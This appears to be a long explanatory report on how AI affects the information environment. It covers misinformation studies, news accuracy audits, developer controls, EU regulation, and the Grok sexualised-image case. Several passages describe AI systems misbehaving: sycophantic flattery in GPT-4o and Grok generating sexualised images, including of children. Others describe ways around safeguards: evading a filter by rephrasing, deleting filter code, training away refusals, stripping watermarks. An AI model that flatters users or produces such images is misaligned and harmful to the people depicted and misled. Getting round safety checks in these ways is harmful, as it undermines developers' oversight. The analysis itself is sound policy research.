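Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, classified 7.33% of 82,076 misleading posts on X as AI-generated. Users had flagged the posts between January 2023 and January 2025 through Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. The researchers used a language model to identify notes that mentioned AI, and counted the posts with such notes as AI-generated. These posts were more likely than other misleading posts to go viral, though the language model rated them less believable.

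Both figures depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved, which is easier with a strange picture than with fluent text. About 87% of the AI posts on X contained an image or video, compared with 70% of the other posts. Both figures also stop around the start of 2025, before video generators recently improved. Neither covers private conversations with chatbots, where no other user can flag a false answer.

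### How well assistants convey the news

To study conversations with AI assistants, researchers have to ask the questions themselves. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

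The 45% can include answers that got every fact right but credited the wrong broadcaster, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The broadcasters also have an interest in receiving credit, and their journalists asked the assistants to use their own organisation's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. Still, one in five answers had a major accuracy problem, which is a lot for anyone who relies on the assistants for news.

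The assistants were already improving. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in a round the BBC ran alone, and the BBC's own figure fell to 37% in the joint study a few months later. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both rounds, so these figures don't describe current assistants, but they are a baseline for later audits.

Unlike NewsGuard's test of claims from the Pravda network, this audit used ordinary questions about the news. But it did not measure what users would otherwise have learned from a search engine, a newspaper or a friend, so it cannot show whether assistants leave people worse informed.

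### Fewer visits, less reporting?

An accurate answer can also do harm if people who get it no longer visit the site the information came from. In March 2025, Pew researchers followed the browsing of 900 American adults. People who saw an AI summary at the top of a Google search clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of cases, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of cases. Some of those people would not have clicked anyway, because Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which a sentence or two may answer.

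The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* reported that Google searches sent about a third less traffic to a large group of news publishers in November 2025 than a year before. Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8% over several months of 2025 compared with the year before, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it. The foundation noticed the fall only after improving how it separates people from bots. It blamed AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for video.

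The best causal evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to use, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites. The average quality of the remaining posts, judged by users' votes, hardly changed, so the decline was not limited to poor posts.

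Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no decline in Reddit's programming forums comparable to the one on Stack Overflow, perhaps because people also go to those forums for company. Stack Overflow's decline may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen on sites that offer more than answers.

Losing visits to AI summaries can make it harder for a newspaper to pay for reporting. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and each visit earns 2 cents from advertising, so the story needs a million visits to cover its cost. If a third of those visits disappear, the newspaper loses almost $7,000 on the story. A rewritten press release that costs $100 needs only 5,000 visits and remains profitable. An editor who has to save money will therefore tend to cut the investigation, even though the AI summary may depend on it. People who read the summary benefit from the investigation without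 helping to pay for it.

When French state television began to carry advertising in 1968, national newspapers lost advertisers. In *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (2019), Charles Angelucci and Julia Cagé compared these newspapers with local ones, which the change affected less, and found that the national papers then employed fewer journalists.

There is good evidence that AI reduced activity on one large site, and that losing advertising can reduce reporting. It is much less clear whether AI answers have so far reduced the amount of original reporting. Newspapers were cutting staff long before 2022, and social networks had already reduced the traffic they sent to news sites. Subscriptions, public funding or payments from AI companies could also replace some of the lost income, though probably not for a small local paper with little bargaining power.

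### Worry, reliance and knowledge

Surveys can show how many people rely on AI, even when they have a low opinion of it. The Standard (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, describes a poll of American voters by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five planned to use it to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary.

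These answers are compatible, because people often consult a source they would not rank first, and a search engine may show a summary to someone who never asked for one. Campaigns have already adapted. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks what language models output about candidates and recommends ways to influence it.

News habits had changed less by 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories and found that 7% used a chatbot for news each week, rising to 15% of those under 25. Although 58% worried about telling true from false online, 40% said they trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. The global average gives no sign that AI eroded trust in news during its first years of mass use, but an average can stay level while some countries or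 groups lose trust and others gain it.

Dolezal and colleagues found that most American adults they surveyed thought AI text was bringing them more false information and making writing styles more alike. The researchers tested both beliefs on monthly samples of new websites and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either factual errors or similarity of style. Websites did become more alike in meaning, and more cheerful in tone, as AI text spread. With only 33 months of data, though, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.34 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a modest decline in accuracy.

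Changes in behaviour are stronger evidence than opinions. On a Reddit forum where members guess whether a picture or video is real, the odds that they would mistake a genuine post for AI rose by about 16% a month, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). They also seemed to get better at catching AI posts, so they were probably growing more suspicious of every post. The liar's dividend depends on this kind of doubt. But people join that forum to look for fakes, so they may be more suspicious there than when they read the news.

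The evidence on how chatbots affect political knowledge is encouraging. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 election. Their paper, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), reports randomised experiments with nearly 2,900 people, in which participants who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the web. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. Bestvater and colleagues report that about half of American adults now use chatbots, 24% of them daily, so saving even a little time on each question could add up to a large benefit.

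How much people learn from a chatbot depends on what they use it for. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, had people draft public comments with and without AI. AI help made writing much easier for people at every level of education but did not improve their understanding of the policy. People may learn from a chatbot's answers to their questions, but they can submit a comment it wrote for them without learning much.

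### The missing comparison

Luettgau and colleagues could compare people who used a chatbot with people who did not, but nobody can do the same for a whole society, because ChatGPT reached most of the world at almost the same time. This limits what the statistical links in Dolezal and colleagues' study can show. AI text increased almost steadily from 2022 to 2025, so anything else that rose over those years would correlate with it, whether or not AI was the cause. For example, websites might have become more cheerful because more of them were selling something.

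Partial comparisons help, as with the petition tool and Stack Overflow, but the groups compared are rarely fully separate. Russian programmers could read answers on Stack Overflow, and some could reach ChatGPT through a foreign connection. Because of this interference, the comparison sites may also have lost activity to AI, in which case the Stack Overflow study understates the effect.

Comparing languages is another possible test of whether AI text makes the web less varied. Visokay and colleagues put the share of AI text at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. If AI text reduces variety, variety should have fallen faster in English. But English also has more advertisers, more readers outside its home countries and a different mix of sites, any of which could have changed in the same years. A faster decline in English would therefore strengthen the case that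 AI text reduces variety, but it wouldn't show how much of the decline AI had caused.

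## What controls on the model can reach

A developer can act against people who abuse its product without first settling how AI affects society. Under the misuse framing, the developer should train its models to refuse harmful requests, ban suspicious accounts, restrict access to risky capabilities and mark what its models produce. These are model-level controls, which a developer applies to its own models or accounts. Developers introduced most of them to stop bad actors, but some can also reduce unintended harm.

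### What happened after a refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests mainly by rewarding such refusals late in training. Many also add filters that check the request, the answer or both. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how such filters can block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request to show Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, but a user could get a violent picture by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Newer filters are probably more precise, but they still cannot detect what a user will do with the result.

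Even when a model refuses, the user may have other ways to proceed. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan involved posting hostile comments, sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

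OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag on several sites, with cartoons that the company's models do not appear to have made. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most viewed cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within a few days.

The refusal may have delayed the campaign or made it clumsier, but nobody can compare it with a version that ChatGPT helped to plan. The removals are a more likely reason for the tiny audience, although OpenAI probably missed some of the posts.

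Refusals are also inconsistent. In the operations that OpenAI described in June 2026, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying but did write the comments about data centres and electricity bills, which looked like ordinary complaints. The operators who criticised American tariffs also generated batches of comments in Chinese, some of which repeated antisemitic claims that a model could have recognised as objectionable without knowing who was asking.

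### Accounts, access and watermarks

Investigators who monitor accounts have more evidence of misuse than a model answering one request. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. A single comment about electricity prices proves nothing, but it is more suspicious if the same account writes its instructions in Chinese, asks for comments in the voices of various Americans, and then wants help with a report on avoiding Facebook's detection systems. The company can ban the account, but the operator may open another or switch to a different model. Monitoring also involves examining conversations that users may have thought were private.

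If people use a model through the developer's servers and cannot copy it, the developer can check customers' identities, reserve some features for approved users and withdraw access from those who break the rules. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but the operators in both June cases got around this restriction with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

Such limits work best when the risky capability is easy to separate from the useful ones. A voice-cloning company could require proof that customers have permission to copy a voice, which would hinder an impersonator like Steve Kramer and inconvenience few others. Persuasive writing is much harder to restrict this way, because people also need it for job applications, advertisements and speeches.

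Watermarks are meant to help people recognise AI output after it has left the developer's service. In one method, the model slightly favours certain words, and a detector counts them. Suppose the favoured words make up half of human writing and 60% of watermarked writing. In a 400-word article, a human would use about 200 of them and the model about 240. If each word were chosen independently, fewer than one human article in 20,000 would reach 240. But a watermarked 25-word comment would contain about 15 favoured words, and roughly one human comment in five would have at least that many. The method therefore suits long articles better than the short posts that many influence operations produce.

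Paraphrasing the text with another model can remove a watermark. A developer could instead keep a database of everything its model writes and search the web for matches, but Anderljung and Hazell note that this raises privacy concerns, takes a lot of computing power and sometimes produces false matches. Detectors that need neither a watermark nor a database were weak at first. An early OpenAI classifier caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In a collection where AI wrote a tenth of the texts, about three quarters of those the classifier flagged would be human-written.

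Even a perfect watermark would show only which tool made a piece of content, not why it was made, so a campaign's lawful advertisement and a foreign agent's fake testimonial could carry the same mark.

### Models that run on anyone's computer

All these controls are weaker on open-weight models. A developer cannot monitor or ban someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Refusals built into the model take more work to remove, but a determined user can train them away. A user who controls the software can also turn off a watermark.

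The user in the Takaichi case described operations that ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. Anyone who can do the same can get around a ChatGPT refusal, at least for tasks those models do well enough.

Some measures still work after a model's release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did with sexual images. This would do little against propaganda, because a model learns to write propaganda and to write about politics from the same texts. Anderljung and Hazell also suggest training a separate detector to recognise a particular model's output and keeping the detector private, so that forgers cannot test their output against it.

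Controls on closed models still catch some people who could have used other models. The operators in the June cases used ChatGPT to write about American technology even though Chinese models were available, and OpenAI could not say why.

### What prevention costs everyone else

Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between stopping harmful uses and permitting good ones the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

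Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

If the product is greater than 1, the control prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for political comments, 1,000 of them from covert operators. A filter that stops 90% of the operators' requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the others would block 900 covert comments and 49,950 honest ones. It is worth using only if a covert comment does more than about 55 times as much harm as an honest one does good. Suppose instead that investigators review whole accounts, and that they stop only half of the covert requests but wrongly block just one honest request in 10,000. They would block 500 covert comments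 and about 100 honest ones, so the review is worth using if a covert comment does more than about a fifth as much harm as an honest one does good.

These figures assume that a blocked request is never fulfilled elsewhere. If the operators move to an open-weight model, blocking prevents less misuse on average and the balance gets worse. Ordinary users can switch too, but someone who wants a single comment may be less willing to than a team paid to produce thousands.

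Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting capabilities makes most sense when the potential harm is large, later measures are inadequate and the restriction can be well targeted. This standard gives only weak support for refusing to write political comments, since one comment does little harm and a platform can remove it. Restricting the cloning of politicians' voices is easier to justify, because a fake call on the eve of an election may do its damage before anyone can correct it.

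### Defences further down the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password, may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. It is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could rule out phishing only by refusing to write emails.

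The same is true of much propaganda. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise real news stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found that true but misleading content on social media had increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content. The operators of Bogus Bylines asked ChatGPT to edit an article and write to an editor, as an honest freelance journalist might.

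A developer could supply more context by giving the model extensive information about each user. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would give the model more access than it needs, against a basic rule of computer security, and would create new ways to steal personal data. They prefer to strengthen defences where attackers use AI's output, such as email filters and systems that detect coordinated accounts, which also work against human writers and users of open-weight models. They accept that refusals deter casual offenders and are right for content that is harmful whatever its purpose, such as images of child sexual abuse.

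The Takaichi campaign fits their argument, since the refusal did not stop it and platforms quickly removed many of its accounts. But attackers can also exploit downstream defences. The same ChatGPT user described a scheme to provoke the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then file thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. X had restricted Hui's account, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause.

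The best argument for developers is that they can see coordination that no single platform can. X could see the campaign's tweets and Pixiv could see its cartoons, but one ChatGPT account referred to work on more than 300 foreign platforms and to 300 operators in a single province. The user's status report also named the campaign's hashtag. OpenAI then found an X account that had posted the hashtag and had insulted Li Ying ten months earlier. This linked the campaign to attacks on dissidents. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

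Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this point. They think it is far easier to identify malicious accounts in retrospect than to build safety into a model, and they propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. Their disagreement with developers is therefore mainly about refusals. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI learned most of what it did from reports that the user submitted and ChatGPT edited. If the model had been stricter, the user might have left before investigators learned as much, although a more careful user would never have revealed that information.

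### Seven ways for institutions to fail

Investigators have no account to ban when the harm comes from millions of acceptable requests. In a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways AI could damage democratic institutions and sort them by how each relates to alignment, as follows.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more submissions than they can handle | Independent of it |
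| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than people can check and correct it | Independent of it |
| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI companies | Independent of it |
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models use a narrower range of arguments | Caused by current methods |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots harden the views their users already hold | Caused by current methods |
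| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also import its developer's values | Caused by current methods |
| Unauditable authority | People cannot examine or contest decisions that involve AI | Worsened by its shortcomings |

An incident in Idaho illustrates congestion. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write 1,001 comments on the state's Medicaid programme and submitted them. According to Anderljung and Hazell, officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they were written. Partly in response, the federal government's comment website added tests meant to keep out automated programs. But if 1,001 citizens each used AI to write one honest comment, officials would have just as many to read, even with those tests and a better-aligned model.

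Training itself can make a model's answers more homogeneous. Suppose 60% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer an explanation of homelessness that stresses housing costs, and 40% prefer one that stresses addiction. A model trained only to win the most approval would give the housing explanation every time, so the view that 40% preferred would disappear from its answers. Real training is less extreme, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that it has the same tendency. Developers could also reward variety, though this would make answers somewhat less consistent. Those who sell models for scientific research have a commercial reason to do so, but a government office or a bank may prefer cautious, uniform language.

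Better alignment would solve part of the problem of unauditable authority. Suppose an AI system rejects a disability claim and cites a missing medical report. An appeals panel can question a human official under oath, but it has no reliable way to confirm that the missing report was the system's actual reason. It could resubmit the claim with the report included and see whether the decision changes. More faithful explanations would help, but the panel would still face far more decisions than it could review, and a supplier might refuse to disclose how the system works.

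How these harms are sorted depends on what one means by alignment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues blame belief reinforcement on alignment because developers train models to please their users. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the same flattery would count as misalignment, which better training should remove. Normative centralisation, by contrast, can occur even when a model does exactly what its developer wants.

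### Training a model not to flatter

Belief reinforcement is the failure developers have most visibly tried to correct. Experiments have linked sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, to more extreme attitudes. Sycophancy arises partly from training. Developers have no verified answers to most disputed questions, so they train models on people's judgements of which answers are helpful, and people often like being told they are right.

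In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the withdrawal a partial remedy because the incentive to please users remained. They propose training several models together on tasks in which flattery worsens the group's performance and honest disagreement improves it. A model that learned to disagree usefully in such a task would still need testing with people, who may be upset or may have information the model lacks.

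A developer can test for sycophancy even when people disagree about the right answer. The developer can ask a model to assess the same evidence for two users, one who supports gun control and one who opposes it. If the assessment changes, the model is adapting its judgement to the user. However, a model that gave both users the same slanted answer would pass this test.

Some researchers have tried to reduce slant by letting the public help decide how a model should behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens drafted the principles used in training. The resulting models showed less bias than models trained on developers' own principles and did about as well on safety tests. So who writes the principles seems to matter, though a model that scores lower on a bias test may still treat some political views unfairly.

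The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, also covers balance and autonomy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a revision on 29 October that organises the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

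Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that, under the new Spec, a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user would like it. In one example, a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on government agencies. A good answer covers the arguments of the decision's supporters and critics, rather than describing it only as Democrats might.

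The Spec also warns against the opposite mistake of deciding privately what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The Supreme Court example is easy because both sides have recognised arguments, but giving both sides equal weight would mislead a user who asks whether vaccines cause autism. Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and a developer that does so will sometimes be wrong.

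Manipulation is just as hard to define. A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory and one that talks someone into supporting a policy may both do it by presenting well-chosen facts. Neither a rule against false statements nor a rule against changing people's minds would distinguish between them. Defining manipulation as influence that would fail if the person knew about it also seems wrong, because that would exclude the slanted writing assistants, whose effect was not reduced by warnings.

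OpenAI is wary of giving its models a mission to improve society. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for restraint, but a developer still has to choose how its model answers when the user has given no instruction.

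Good rules work only if the model follows them. By February 2025, when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had begun collecting difficult prompts to test its models against the Spec. In October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

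### When a billion people share a default

Small changes to a default matter more when many people use the same model. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1% of them ask it about a disputed policy in a given week. If an update slants its answers slightly, and this raises support for the policy by half a percentage point among those 10 million people, the policy gains 50,000 supporters. None of the conversations would look unusual, and the developer might not have noticed the slant.

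Mistakes partly cancel out when they come from many separate sources, but not when they come from a shared one. If 1,000 advisers with equal audiences each lean to one side or the other by about 5 points, independently of the rest, their average lean will typically be about 5/√1000, or 0.16 points. If they all repeat the answers of one model that leans by 5 points, the average lean is 5 points. Rival newspapers can also criticise one another's slant in public, while a chatbot's answers are private, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out.

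An update that makes such a model less slanted or less flattering therefore changes the information environment directly. Although it is a model-level control, its effect is systemic, and no one has to identify a culprit for it to work. A developer can also introduce or reverse it within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. However, a faulty update spreads just as fast. If a developer overcorrects for flattery, for example, the model may start disagreeing with millions of users when they are right.

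How much one developer can achieve this way depends on its competitors. Most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' research preferred the sycophantic chatbot when given a choice. If a company makes its model more candid and many of its users leave for a rival that flatters them, the harm may stay much the same. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the harm would then have a structural cause, and reducing it would require several developers to change together.

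## What rules for platforms and institutions can reach

Competing developers seldom change together unless a law or a large customer makes them. Governments and other institutions can also act on the places where AI output ends up, such as feeds, newsrooms and public offices. For platforms, this is called platform governance, which covers the rules, designs and laws that determine how platforms rank, label, remove and pay for content. The European Union has gone furthest. Two of its laws require companies to reduce "systemic risk", but they define it differently.

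### Two laws, one phrase

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these services to assess four kinds of systemic risk every year, and again before launching a feature that could critically affect those risks. The four are the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate, elections and public security, and harm to health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and how outsiders might manipulate the service, so the law covers deliberate misuse as well as harm that nobody intended. Article 35 requires reasonable and effective countermeasures, which can include changing the ranking or clearly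 labelling deepfakes.

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it comes specifically from a general-purpose model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 lists four risks for them to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, the only one of the four that is mainly about the information environment.

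Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the older DSA has a better concept of systemic risk than the AI Act. In finance, systemic risk depends on how institutions are connected, so it makes little sense to look for it in the abilities of a single model. Under the AI Act, a model can also lose its systemic-risk status when a more capable one appears, even though its dangers and users remain the same.

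False statements made up by a chatbot on its own website could fall outside both the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act (DSA). Under what Hacker and colleagues consider the prevailing reading of the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models. Newer models generally make up less than older ones, so this risk may not qualify, however many people rely on the answers. The DSA can cover false statements about elections or individuals, but only when a very large platform or search engine includes the chatbot. The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest services, and when Hacker and colleagues wrote, it was considering whether to bring ChatGPT's search function under the law.

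Hacker and colleagues propose that systemic risk can arise at four levels. The first is a single model that many organisations depend on, where one bias can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once. The second is a group of models that fail together, for example because they were trained on similar data. The third is a platform with a model built into it, which spreads the model's output and uses people's reactions to choose what to show next. The fourth is an institution, such as a court, bank or police force, that makes a model part of how it reaches decisions.

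These levels help a regulator decide where to look, but they do not establish how serious a harm must be to qualify. Hacker and colleagues exclude isolated errors, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. But large-scale discrimination, false statements and environmental damage all meet their criteria, so the concept may be too broad to help a regulator set priorities. They accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain developers, for instance to spare small companies, but they want the law to state this as a policy choice, without implying that other models are safe.

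### Grok: a model and a platform in one product

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children. The *New York Times* counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

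These images mainly harmed the people in them, and few were meant to mislead the public. The case matters for the information environment because it tests which laws apply to a product that is both a model and a platform. The model made the images, while the platform supplied the photographs and the audience, and let users see others doing the same.

Companies and governments disagree about who was responsible. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while facing lawsuits that blamed the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The man may well be culpable, but by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, withholding the feature would have prevented nearly all of the three million images, far more than removing any one user.

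Regulators have used at least four kinds of law, including the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In January 2026 the European Commission opened a DSA case into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it had sent the required report before adding it. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X to cover the platform's switch to a Grok-based recommender system (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The extension is more directly relevant to public debate because Grok models may now influence which posts people see.

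The Commission had still not decided the case in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Leaving Grok out also weakens the link between the DSA and the AI Act, which presumes that a large platform's risk management under the DSA covers the models built into it, unless significant new risks emerge. If the platform's report omits a model, both laws can end up relying on an assessment that nobody made.

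In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened a case against X in January under the Online Safety Act. By October it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate whether the separate Grok app was used to make illegal images, because the Act does not fully cover chatbots. The company, now called SpaceXAI, still restricted that app after talks with Ofcom. Restrictions had not always worked. Reuters had found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

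French prosecutors are using criminal law. In May they opened a judicial investigation into X as part of a wider inquiry into alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, and asked judges to place Musk and several of his companies under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate civil suits accusing the companies of presenting Grok as safer than it was. No court has ruled on those claims, according to Libnanews' *Grok*.

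Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of how advanced a model is. Developers must build in technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

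Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, as saying that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology". Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. Vergnolle's case is strong for Grok on X, because the DSA already required X to deal with the danger. The ban adds most against small standalone apps, which the DSA's risk duties do not cover, but these are also the hardest to police. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

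On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps out of their stores, search results and feeds, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. A regulator that cannot enforce its rules against an app's maker abroad can still press the few companies through which most people find the app.

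### Labels

Article 50 of the AI Act covers all AI-generated content, harmful or not. Developers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. People and organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must label them visibly. Text needs no such label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An editor who accepted an article from one of the invented journalists described in Bogus Bylines could therefore publish it without a label.

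The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave developers until 2 December to start marking output from systems already on the market, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained. That extension has now expired. Developers who fail to mark output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). By 31 July, about 190 organisations had signed a separate, voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

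Labels help people recognise AI content, but their effect is limited. In one experiment, they raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, which means people still missed nearly four in five.

Even people who notice a label may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated, to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 2024). The label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on policy arguments (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Almost everyone believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded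 them.

An AI label indicates how something was made, but readers usually want to know whether it is true. As more ordinary writers use AI, its use becomes a poorer guide to accuracy. If a quarter of web pages contain some AI text, labelling them all would put a warning on a great deal of accurate material. If only some AI content is labelled, people may take the rest to be genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-checks in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate.

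Election rules in the United States also rely mainly on disclosure. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Most require a disclaimer on deceptive AI-made election material, while Minnesota and Texas ban some of it in the weeks before an election. But in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The judge also found that a second California law, against distributing such deepfakes, violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

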